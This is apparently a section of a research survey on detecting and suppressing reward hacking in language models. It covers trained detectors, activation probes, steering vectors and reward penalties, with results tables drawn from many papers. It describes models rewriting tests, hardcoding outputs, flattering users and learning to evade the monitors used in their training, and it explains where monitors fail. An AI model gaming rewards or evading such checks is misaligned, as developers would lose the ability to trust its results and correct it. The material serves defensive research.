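### Detectors trained on labelled hacks

Training on labelled hacks could make a small, cheap monitor more useful. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, to answer YES for a hack or NO for a clean response. They scored each response by comparing the probabilities of the two answers. They left out one source at a time, trained on the other five, and repeated each experiment three times.

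| Source left out | Responses | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski's reward hacking prompts | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
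| Average over sources | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Training helped on five of the six sources, but almost all of the average gain comes from Jozdien's dataset. The average change across the other five is slightly negative. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, without training, had an average AUROC of 0.951, which is higher than the trained model's. A developer who can afford a stronger judge may gain more from using it than from training a weak one.

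School of Reward Hacks and Jozdien's data, the two largest sources, both contain style gaming and evaluation gaming, but transfer between them worked in only one direction. Training on School of Reward Hacks and the smaller sources greatly improved detection on Jozdien's data, while training on Jozdien's data and the smaller sources made detection on School of Reward Hacks worse. Part of the reason may be that leaving out School of Reward Hacks removes the most training data.

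The drop may also occur because detectors pick up differences in style or subject between hacks and clean responses that have nothing to do with hacking. School of Reward Hacks mostly pairs a hacking response with a clean response to the same prompt. Jozdien's dataset has no such pairs, so a detector trained on it can pick up these differences. Quan and colleagues say they can't rule out such cues in sources without pairs, but they did not test whether the cues explain the drop.

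The same model had an AUROC of 0.997 when its training data included examples from all six sources, and it averaged 0.895 on sources left out of training. The chance of ranking a random hack below a random clean response rises from 0.3% to 10.5%, which is similar to the loss that Fomin found for prompt attacks. The difference between the two AUROCs is only a rough measure of the generalization gap, because 0.997 is a pooled figure for a different set of test examples.

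Training also made some of the detector's mistakes far more confident. Quan and colleagues measured this with log loss, which penalises a detector heavily for giving a low probability to the correct answer. On the omitted sources, average log loss rose from 0.550 to 1.373. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.693, so the trained detector's probabilities were worse on average than that, even though training had improved how well it ranked responses. A threshold chosen from its results on known sources could work badly on new ones.

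The detector could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so Quan and colleagues cut the middle out of longer transcripts. Any hack in the part they cut would be missing from the input. This could partly explain the small gain on TRACE, and a detector with a higher token limit might do better.

For School of Reward Hacks, they also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for accurate probabilities. AUROC on that source rose by 0.018 instead of falling. They ran this experiment only once and the gain was not statistically significant, so the result mainly suggests that the large loss is avoidable.

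#### A different answer format

The gap was much larger when the format changed. RH-Detect has a separate set of multiple-choice questions, in which the "hack" is one of the listed answers. Quan and colleagues trained the same model on each format and tested it on both.

| Training | AUROC on open-ended responses | AUROC on multiple-choice questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Open-ended responses | 0.997 | 0.445 |
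| Multiple-choice questions | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Each detector was nearly perfect on the format it was trained on, but on the other format it did no better than guessing and worse than the untrained model. The detectors had evidently learned something much narrower than the idea of reward hacking.

These two sets also differ in their sources and types of hack, since sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a new format from the effect of a new type of hack.

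#### Why leaving out a source does not isolate the exploit

The same problem affects the test that leaves out one source at a time, because a new source also brings a different task, way of writing transcripts and labelling method. Any of these changes could cause a drop on School of Reward Hacks, and a good result on another source might only mean that its hacks resemble those in the training data.

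Two of the omitted sources contain a whole category that the other five lack. Countdown-Code has all the reward tampering, and MALT has all the deception. With training, AUROC rose to 0.999 on Countdown-Code and 0.937 on MALT. But the Countdown-Code result is little evidence of whether a detector can learn to recognise new exploits from old ones. The training data still included rewritten tests, which are similar to the hack in Countdown-Code, and the model already recognised that hack before any training, with an AUROC of 0.969.

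### Clues that give the label away

A detector can get an excellent score on Terminal Wrench without learning much about hacking, because the instruction to look for ways around the tests is still visible in the original hacking transcripts. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that a classifier that only counted words in an agent's first two actions identified these transcripts with an AUROC of about 0.97.

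Terminal Wrench also includes versions in which a language model has removed the instruction and rewritten the agent's comments. Belenky and colleagues searched these versions for phrases such as "authorized Red Team QA Agent" and had another language model look for less obvious signs that someone had assigned the agent a hacking role. They flagged and removed 1,246 of the 3,632 transcripts (34.3%).

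Belenky and colleagues then trained a small detector on the remaining data. A network with 14 million parameters turned each transcript into 128 numbers, and a simple classifier used those numbers to predict whether the agent had hacked. On 442 transcripts from tasks not seen in training, the detector caught 91% of the hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. They estimate that the detector costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much to run as GPT-5.4.

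The small detector was trained on thousands of transcripts from this dataset, produced by the same three models as the test transcripts, while GPT-5.4 was not trained on the dataset at all. The training and test sets had different tasks, but the training set could still include every type of exploit in the test set. A fair test of which detector is better at catching new hacks would use transcripts from another source or leave an exploit type out of training.

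The small detector also depended heavily on what agents wrote about their own actions. On a larger test set, its AUROC was 0.947 with the agents' reasoning and 0.621 without it. A version trained without the reasoning reached 0.763. In another test, a language model rewrote the reasoning of 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language and left the commands unchanged. The detector then missed seven of them, so it had partly learned to recognise talk of cheating.

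GPT-5.4's large loss of recall in Terminal Wrench showed that untrained judges can also depend on an agent's comments. But the effect varies with the judge. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from transcripts, AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen 3.5 Flash but rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The agent's account of its actions may have distracted the smaller model more than it helped.

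An instruction to cheat can make a transcript look suspicious even if the agent doesn't hack. In Terminal Wrench, GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to agents that were told to cheat but did not succeed in hacking, and 0.05 to agents that were never told to. Belenky and colleagues treat all the agents in the first group as having refused to hack, but some may have tried and failed, and Quan and colleagues class the unrewarded attempts as ambiguous. The high scores could therefore reflect real attempts as well as the suspicious wording.

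These problems make it risky to substitute hacks produced on request for hacks that models come up with on their own. Kezendirane cites a study by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on requested hacks often failed to generalise to hacks that arose during reinforcement learning.

### From one type of hack to another

None of these experiments leaves out each exploit type in turn. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test with three broad types of hack: sycophancy, length bias (a model pads its answers because the reward model prefers long ones), and code gaming, such as hardcoding test outputs.

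Their detector, called the Auditor, does not read transcripts. It uses the activations of the reward model, the separate model that scores responses during training, so it is closer to an activation probe than to a judge. The method works as follows:

1. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection by the Auditor.
2. The researchers collect Hacker responses that are likely to be exploits, using the score S = (1 − C) × G. G is how far the response's reward exceeds that of a response people preferred. C measures whether the response differs from a rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. S is high when the reward is suspiciously large and the direction is wrong.
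3. The Auditor learns to tell these responses from preferred ones. It keeps training as the Hacker finds new tricks.
4. A new model then trains on the reward multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's probability that a response is genuine and γ sets how strict it is. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%.

The Auditor's average AUROC was 0.82 when it was tested on the type of hack it had trained on. Its AUROC was almost as high, at 0.75 to 0.77, when it trained on sycophancy and was tested on length bias, or the reverse. When it trained on code gaming and was tested on another type, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, only slightly better than guessing. Beigi and colleagues found that code gaming forms a separate cluster in the reward model's activations.

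This pattern seems plausible because padding an answer and flattering a user both exploit how a reward model scores writing, while hardcoding a test output exploits a test. It also fits the malware results, in which detection carried over well between some families and hardly at all between others. However, three types are too few to show which of these outcomes is more common among reward hacks.

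The Auditor also made some hacks rarer during training even when it had not trained on them:

- Training the Auditor on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178.
- Training it on length bias cut the rate of sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%.
- Training it on sycophancy cut the rate of code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%.

The fall in code gaming is surprising because the Auditor could hardly detect it. Reducing rewards across the board may have weakened training, so that the model learned less of everything, including how to hack. The main experiments support this explanation. In them, a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model, with no detector, reduced code gaming to 47.9% on Llama-2-7B. The transfer test appears to have used the same model, and the Auditor trained on sycophancy did no better there than this penalty.

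The other two results are stronger evidence of transfer. The standard penalty left sycophancy at 57.6% and response length at 271 tokens, both much higher than with an Auditor trained on the other type. To settle the question for code gaming, the researchers could replace the Auditor's scores with random ones that reduce rewards by the same amount on average.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models learn to evade the specific monitors used in their training, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training.

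## Do probes on a model's internal activations recognise new hacks?

Activation probes almost perfectly detect reward hacks that work the same way as the hacks in their training data. Few researchers have tested them on types of exploit absent from that data. The results so far suggest that a probe loses little accuracy when the new exploit is closely related to the one it was trained on, but may lose nearly all of it when the two are as different as flattery and hardcoded test answers.

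### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B). To build a probe, researchers take four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled examples of hacking and honest behaviour, and record the activations at one or more layers.
2. Reduce each example to a single list of numbers h, for instance by averaging over its tokens.
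3. Find a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the difference between their means, v = mean(hacking) − mean(honest). Another is to fit a linear classifier such as logistic regression and use its weights.
4. Score new text by how far its activations extend along that direction, which is v·h / ‖v‖, and flag it if the score is above a threshold.

A probe can go wrong at the third step if all the training hacks are of one type. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, one that tracks the intent to cheat and one that tracks whether the agent is editing a test file. The training hacks all rewrite tests, and their activations average (1, 3), while those of the honest runs average (0, 0). The direction is v = (1, 3), which has length 3.16, and the threshold halfway between the two groups is 1.58.

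| Run | Intent | Test edit | Score | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, leaves the tests alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Known hack, rewrites the tests | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | Yes |
| New hack, hardcodes the answers | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | No |
| Honest, repairs a broken test on request | 0 | 3 | 2.85 | Yes |

This probe classifies its training data perfectly, but it misses the new hack and flags the honest repair. Logistic regression would give much the same direction, because the intent and the edit always appear together in the training data. Better honest examples would fix this. If the honest runs had all been test repairs, averaging (0, 3), the direction would be (1, 0), which measures only intent. But with thousands of numbers instead of two, researchers can't easily tell which features to balance.

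### Probes tested on familiar kinds of hack

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a probe on new models, but not on new exploits. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time, and fitted a linear classifier at each layer to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

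The researchers applied this monitor to further versions, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking data. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. But the hacking data came from the same dataset as before, so the test provides no evidence on whether the monitor recognises unseen exploit types.

The labels are also a problem. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they record which version of the model wrote a response, not whether the response was a hack. The classifiers could therefore have learned to detect which of the two datasets the model was fine-tuned on.

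Jiang and colleagues labelled individual runs instead. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems, and GPT-5.4 judged most of them. The model could edit the tests in some runs but not in others. The test set contained only problems absent from the training set, but the same exploit types appeared in both.

The best probe on the activations from the original run had an AUROC of 0.987, averaged over problems. A classifier using 22 simple features of the final files, such as the number of test cases removed, did nearly as well at 0.985. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the probe caught 92% of the hacks and the classifier caught 75%. A combination of several probes and the 22 features caught 99%.

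Another of their experiments seems at first to show detectors failing badly on a new exploit type. They trained detectors only on successful hacks, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and then evaluated them on all hacking attempts where the model could edit the tests. AUROC was between 0.133 and 0.650, and most detectors generally scored hacks as less suspicious than honest runs. Nearly all the successful hacks in training came from runs with read-only tests, while 98% of the hacking attempts in the test set edited the tests.

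The main cause, though, was how the runs were labelled, not the new exploit type. When Jiang and colleagues trained two probes only on runs with editable tests, AUROC was still 0.44 for one and 0.18 for the other. When they also labelled failed attempts as hacks, keeping the number of positive examples the same, AUROC rose to 0.94 and 0.99. The original labels had put failed tampering in the honest class, so the probes had in effect been trained to treat it as honest. A developer who labels only successful hacks could therefore make a probe perform worse than chance on failed ones.

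The probes did still work when the prompt changed. Most of the prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version also said that hardcoding was acceptable. When the researchers removed this encouragement from the read-only prompt, the share of runs containing hacks fell from 22% to 0.9%. Without retraining, the probes caught 70–87% of the 37 remaining hacks and flagged at most 0.4% of honest runs. This suggests that they had learned more than the wording of the prompt, unlike the classifier that identified Terminal Wrench transcripts from an agent's first two actions.

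Probes add nothing when the hack can be detected from the output alone. In a small arithmetic experiment, the grader had a planted bug that made it accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt gave this wrong answer as a hint. Within about five training steps, the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B went from never copying the hint to always copying it. A probe detected the copies with an AUROC of 0.998 on new prompts, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565.

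A probe would be more useful for catching a disguised hack, so the experimenter changed the grader to require several lines of working. The model solved the problems instead of learning to fake the working. The experiment used one tiny model on one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about whether larger models would learn to disguise their hacks.

### Inputs that change in length or form

A probe can fail because the input is much longer than its training examples, even if the attack is familiar. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short prompts and very long ones, which contained whole code repositories. The table shows three ways to turn token scores into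 a score for the whole prompt.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because harmless text outweighs the attack. If each token of the harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1, a request of 100 tokens averages +2 among 100 other tokens, but almost exactly −1 among 900,000. Taking the highest scores can instead cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score highly by chance. Using short windows largely avoids both problems.

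Disguised attacks were harder to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the short attacks as narratives, the window probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues found that using the probe first and passing only uncertain cases to a language model gave fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

These results are about harmful requests, but length could matter just as much for reward hacks, because an agent may edit one line of a test in the middle of hours of honest work. Jiang and colleagues adapted one of this study's designs, but each turn in their runs had at most 600 new tokens, so their near-perfect scores don't show how well a probe would work on a long transcript.

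The monitored model also changes during training, which could make an old probe unreliable. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that the directions for three concepts, including taking a shortcut, hardly moved during reinforcement learning. Their cosine similarity with the original directions, where 1 means identical, stayed at 0.99 or higher.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports less reassuring results. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on a version of Countdown where it could peek at a forbidden file, and used the probe's direction to shape the reward. The original probe became less reliable at some checkpoints, but refitting it restored scores of 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint. Using the probe in training may have caused the decline. Refitting also requires new labelled hacks, so a developer would have to keep labelling them, as security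 companies do with new malware.

### Signals before the hacking starts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) use the name PRIME for one sign that a model is about to start hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a grader that had three known weaknesses. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before a test could fail, or changing the test configuration.

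At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might exploit the grader. Two other language models scored the answers. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks in the set for which all three answers scored highly. The paper calls these questions "direct probes", but the method relies on the model's written answers, not its activations.

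The PRIME score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. It also helped forecast hacking when little was visible. After 20 steps, checkpoints that had hacked in under 5% of runs but had high PRIME scores averaged a hacking rate of 37%, while those that had already hacked in 15–30% of runs but had low scores were at 25%.

Beigi and colleagues then changed the grader in the middle of training. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model moved to the third, and its answers about that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it more. When they switched to a grader without the weaknesses, hacking fell from 40% to 3% of runs, but the PRIME score barely changed. After they restored the faulty grader, hacking became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Counting hacks alone would not have shown how easily the behaviour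 could return.

The same paper tests real activation probes, and these tests come closest to covering unseen exploit types. For each of the three questions, the researchers subtracted the mean activations for low-scoring answers from the mean for high-scoring ones. They read the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, ordinary held-out examples | AUROC, exploit families held out |
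| --- | --- | --- |
| A high score on whether the solution is correct | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| A high score on whether the grader would accept it | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| A high score on how to exploit the grader | 0.85 | 0.81 |

A loss of 0.04 is encouraging, but these probes predict how well the model will assess a solution, not whether it will hack. The experiment also covered only three exploit families, all aimed at the same Python testing tool.

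The probes gave a signal as early as step 22, but the researchers built them from activations at step 200, when hacking was already common. A developer at step 22 would not have had those activations, so the activation results are weak evidence that a probe could give early warning in practice.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used no known hacks to build their probe. They had models write 1,774 stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, and took the difference in mean activations between the two groups as a "task badness" direction. None of the stories contains an exploit, so the data used to find the direction included none of the hacks in the tests.

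They tested it on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so a model can pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the score usually rose in the turns before a hack. The size of the rise separated cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77, which is far above chance but well below the AUROCs of probes trained on hacks. No fixed threshold would have worked well, because 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

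The direction seems to track struggling more than cheating. When GPT-OSS-20B was given programming problems and a forbidden function that returned the answer, the direction separated hacks from honest solutions but not from honest failures. It also gives little warning when a model cheats straight away. Gemma-4-31B, working on business assignments, usually opened a competitor's submission after at most one rejection, and its score on the direction was higher than in honest runs only at the moment it opened the submission.

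Researchers can also learn features from activations without labels. *Towards Effective Theory of LLMs* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) does this with a method called Representational Effective Theory, which compresses a model's sequence of activations into coarser states that keep the information useful for prediction. Researchers can use these states to predict behaviour such as sycophancy early. The states aren't tailored to known exploits, because the method doesn't need examples of hacks to learn them. But a developer would still need some examples to find out which states are associated with hacking.

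### Do models have one general concept of cheating?

If a model represented every kind of cheating along one direction, a probe that found this direction could detect exploits unlike any in its training data. Training on many exploit types would make the direction easier to find. To extend the two-dimensional example, suppose every hack has a shared component of length 1 and a component of length 3 specific to its type, all at right angles. If the training data contain k types in equal numbers, the specific components partly average out, and a hack of a new type scores 1/√(1 + 9/k).

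| Exploit types in training | Known type of hack | New type of hack | Honest run that resembles a known hack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 33 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

When trained on 33 types of hack, the probe easily distinguishes a new hack from an honest run that only looks like a known one. This could be one reason malware detectors trained on more families did better on unseen ones. But if the types of hack share no component, the probe gives a new type a score of zero, however many types the training data contain.

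The broadest evidence for a shared component comes from *U-Space* (2026), which uses 100 pairs of hacked and genuine responses to the same tasks, covering 33 ways to cheat. In all three models tested, a direction based on the average difference in activations within pairs also separated hacked from genuine responses for unseen ways to cheat. However, the examples given, such as keyword stuffing, padded lists, fabricated citations and remarks addressed to the judge, are all ways to impress a reader, and may have much more in common with one another than with rewriting a test file.

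Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on a reward model's activations. It transferred poorly between hacks that differ more widely, code gaming and either sycophancy or padded answers. This is somewhat indirect evidence against a single concept of cheating, because a different model, the one that writes the responses, could still represent all three as cheating.

The tendency to hack seems to spread between these types. When Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit only code graders, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that steering vectors taken from coding tasks also reduced hacking in other domains. Both results suggest that different hacks have a common cause inside the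 model, but that cause may not be specific to cheating. If it were a general disregard for the user's intentions, for example, it could also be present in many runs without a hack, and a probe for it would raise false alarms.

The evidence fits several concepts, each shared by a group of related hacks, somewhat better than it fits a single concept of cheating. A better test would leave one exploit type out of training at a time and use activations from the model that does the hacking. Jiang and colleagues have released data for a first attempt, with separate labels for test tampering, hardcoded outputs, special-casing of known inputs and ways of bypassing the evaluation. Researchers could train a probe on three of these and test it on the fourth, labelling failed hacking attempts as hacks throughout.

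## Do suppressors built from internal representations stop hacks they were not fitted to?

Suppressors usually work well against the exploit they were built to stop. Few researchers have tested them on other exploits, and the results range from no reduction in hacking to a hacking rate no higher than before training.

Suppressing hacks is harder than detecting them because a suppressor can damage a model's honest work, and a model in training can switch to a different hack.

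Some suppressors change the model's activations while it writes. Others act during training by lowering the reward for suspicious answers or controlling which of the model's parameters learn from them.

### Changing activations while the model works

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it writes. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) gives a simple version for a hacking direction d and a strength α:

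a ← a − αd

Here *a* stands for the activations at one layer for one token. The subtraction can apply to every token or only when a score passes a threshold. The paper treats steering as a way to investigate a model, not as a complete fix.

Meek and colleagues compared this kind of addition with capping, which changes activations only when they have moved too far towards hacking. Let p be how far the activations h extend along a direction v of length 1. Then:

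- addition: h ← h + sv
- capping: h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

Suppose the cap τ is −4. Capping lowers a token with p = 3 to −4 and leaves a token with p = −6 unchanged. Adding the vector with s = −4 would lower both tokens, to −1 and −10. Capping is meant to leave more of the model's honest reasoning unchanged.

They built their main direction from 24 runs in which Qwen3.5-27B worked on impossible coding tasks from ImpossibleBench. They subtracted a direction for sentences in which the model declined to hack from one for sentences in which it was hacking. They then tested the result on 30 other tasks, running each twice, and on the original, solvable versions of those tasks.

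| Method | Hacked the impossible tasks | Solved the original tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Capping at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Capping at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Capping at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Adding the best optimized vector | 0% | 82% |
| Written instruction, no steering | 2% | 77% |

With 60 runs per row, 2% is a single run, so the last four rows are hard to rank. The written instruction, a list of principles against reward hacking, did about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that the instruction is less robust than steering, because adding one sentence that told the model to pass the tests and disregard any rule against it undid most of the improvement. But they did not give that sentence to the steered model, so we don't know whether steering would have been more robust.

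The test tasks came from the same benchmark as the runs used to build the direction, and the model had the same ways to cheat in both. The direction may also depend on this setting. When the model declined to hack, it usually submitted a failing solution, so steering away from hacking also pushes it towards finishing the task. Such steering is less useful where the model can't submit an honest failure.

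#### When the model stops noticing failure

A hacking rate of zero can hide serious damage. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted their "task badness" direction from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B while it worked on one impossible coding task. The table gives the strength of the subtraction as a fraction of the activations' overall size, and its last column covers only runs without a hack.

| Strength | Runs that cheated | Replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradictory tests |
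| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.25, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. At −0.5, it largely lost the ability to recognise failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after reading that the test had failed.

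The stories used to build this direction contain no hacks, so the fall from 97% to 39% is a success on an exploit absent from the data. However, this result comes from one task and one model. The strength of −0.25 was also about ten times the natural rise in task badness before a hack, so it pushed the activations well outside their usual range.

Other directions with no obvious link to cheating also change how often models hack. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a vector from pairs of prompts, one promising an automated grader and the other a human. Steering Qwen3.6-27B with this vector affected reward hacking as well as falsehoods and violent actions, and the researchers aren't sure how to interpret this. So if steering with a direction reduces hacking, that is weak evidence that the direction represents hacking.

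### From coding hacks to natural-language hacks

Meek and colleagues also tested their coding vectors on natural-language tasks from School of Reward Hacks, where the typical exploit is to get a high score from a crude grader. This is one of the few tests of a suppressor on exploits clearly different from those it was fitted to.

They tried three kinds of vector. The first was the direction between hacking and declining. The second came from comparing sentences in which the model cited the written principles with the rest of its reasoning. They optimized the third to make the model less likely to write 108 sentences that committed to a hack and more likely to write fixed sentences that declined to hack.

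They used 91 of the 400 tasks to choose each vector's strength and tested on the other 309. A language model judged whether each answer was a hack or degenerate, meaning broken or useless.

| Vector | Hacks | Degenerate answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Hacking minus declining, added | 28% | 1% |
| References to the principles | 27–30% | 3–9% |
| Optimized, capped | 34% | 3% |
| Optimized, added | 23% | 11% |
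| Optimized with new target sentences, capped | 18–23% | 3–8% |
| Optimized with new target sentences, added | 6–12% | 6–11% |

The original coding vectors reduced hacking from 42% to between 23% and 34%, a much smaller reduction than on coding tasks. They also had to be applied more strongly. The first vector cut coding hacks to 3% or less at strengths of −2 to −8, but its natural-language result used −24. Meek and colleagues do not report how capping that vector, one of their main methods for coding, worked on the new tasks.

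The larger reductions came from vectors refitted with new target sentences. In the original sentences, the model promised to submit its work honestly, which makes little sense for a task with nothing to submit. In the new ones, the model only declined to cheat. The refitting still used the 108 coding hacks, so the training data contained no natural-language hacks.

Even so, a developer could not have done all this for a hack nobody had seen, because they had to know the new kind of task to write suitable sentences and needed examples of it to set the strengths. The result is closer to Drebin with ten samples of a new family than to Drebin with none.

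The coding direction may carry over because it partly tracks dishonesty. When Meek and colleagues steered the model towards hacking while it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often when asked an awkward question. Steering the model away from hacking made the characters more honest, but the effect was smaller.

### Lowering the reward for suspicious answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A suppressor can therefore work by reducing the reward for answers that look like hacks.

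In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang did this with a "shortcut" direction. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems where the model could rewrite run_tests(), the function that checks its answer. Code that ran earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 60 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes a shortcut. Average the differences in activations to get the direction d.
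2. Score each answer by how far its activations extend along d, which gives s = h·d.
3. Compare the score with those of the other answers to the same prompt: z = (s − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1).
4. If z is above zero, replace the reward r with r × (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))). Otherwise leave it alone.

The choice of α matters a great deal. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. With α = 1, the reward for a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1 falls to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. With α = 2, it falls to −1.62, and any positive reward becomes negative whenever the score is above average.

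The table compares this method with others at α = 2. The subtracted penalty replaces r with r − 2z when z is above zero.

| Method | Phi-4-mini hacking rate | Llama-3.2-3B hacking rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Removing the shortcut component while the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
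| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The multiplied penalty also helped the models learn to program. With it, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems, compared with 1.2% when nothing stopped it from hacking and 15.2% when it trained without write access to the tests. Hacking fell from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B. But the judge, which was Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in general terms whether an answer exploited the evaluator, reduced hacking almost as much without using activations.

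Wu and Tang write that in step 2 they read the activations at the prompt's last token, but this can't be right. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations there depend only on the prompt. All 16 answers to a prompt would get the same score, every z would be zero, and the method would change nothing. Elsewhere in the paper they score each answer's own activations, and presumably they did the same here. Anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

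#### Is the shortcut direction new to the exploit?

The sentence pairs come from outside programming, so the direction was built without examples of rewritten tests, but some of the pairs are about gaming a metric. In one pair, the speaker of one sentence plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, while the speaker of the other fixes the underlying problem. The direction therefore draws on written descriptions of reward hacking in other settings, and it still worked on a coding hack.

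The shortcut direction also separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction over two others, deception and awareness of being evaluated, because it tracked this exploit best. They also chose α by its results on this exploit.

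The paper tests no other exploit. It does report results on two more benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but those measure programming skill with test rewriting switched off.

The exploit did change form during training. Without a suppressor, both models first rewrote the tests with real checks, which their own solutions then failed. They went back to solving the problems honestly, and after about 25 steps returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. Both exploits rewrite the tests, so a suppressor that stops them could still miss a different hack, such as hardcoding answers.

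The method could also encourage hacks that the direction doesn't detect. Because z is relative to the other answers, some answers will usually score below average even if all 16 are hacks. With α = 2, those keep their full reward of 3.5 while the rest go to zero or below. Training would then favour the hacks with the lowest shortcut scores. Wu and Tang don't report whether this happened, but it is one possible reason a quarter of Phi-4-mini's answers were still hacks.

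#### Comparing probes, judges and perfect labels

Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared several monitors on almost the same exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could replace the real run_tests() by defining its own. Without a suppressor, its hacking rate rose from about zero to 79%.

They used each monitor in two ways. A penalty subtracted 3 from the reward of a flagged answer, and screening dropped flagged answers from training altogether. With three training runs for each combination, they found that:

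- Perfect labels kept hacking at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening.
- When they flipped a tenth of the perfect labels, the penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one run learned to hack.
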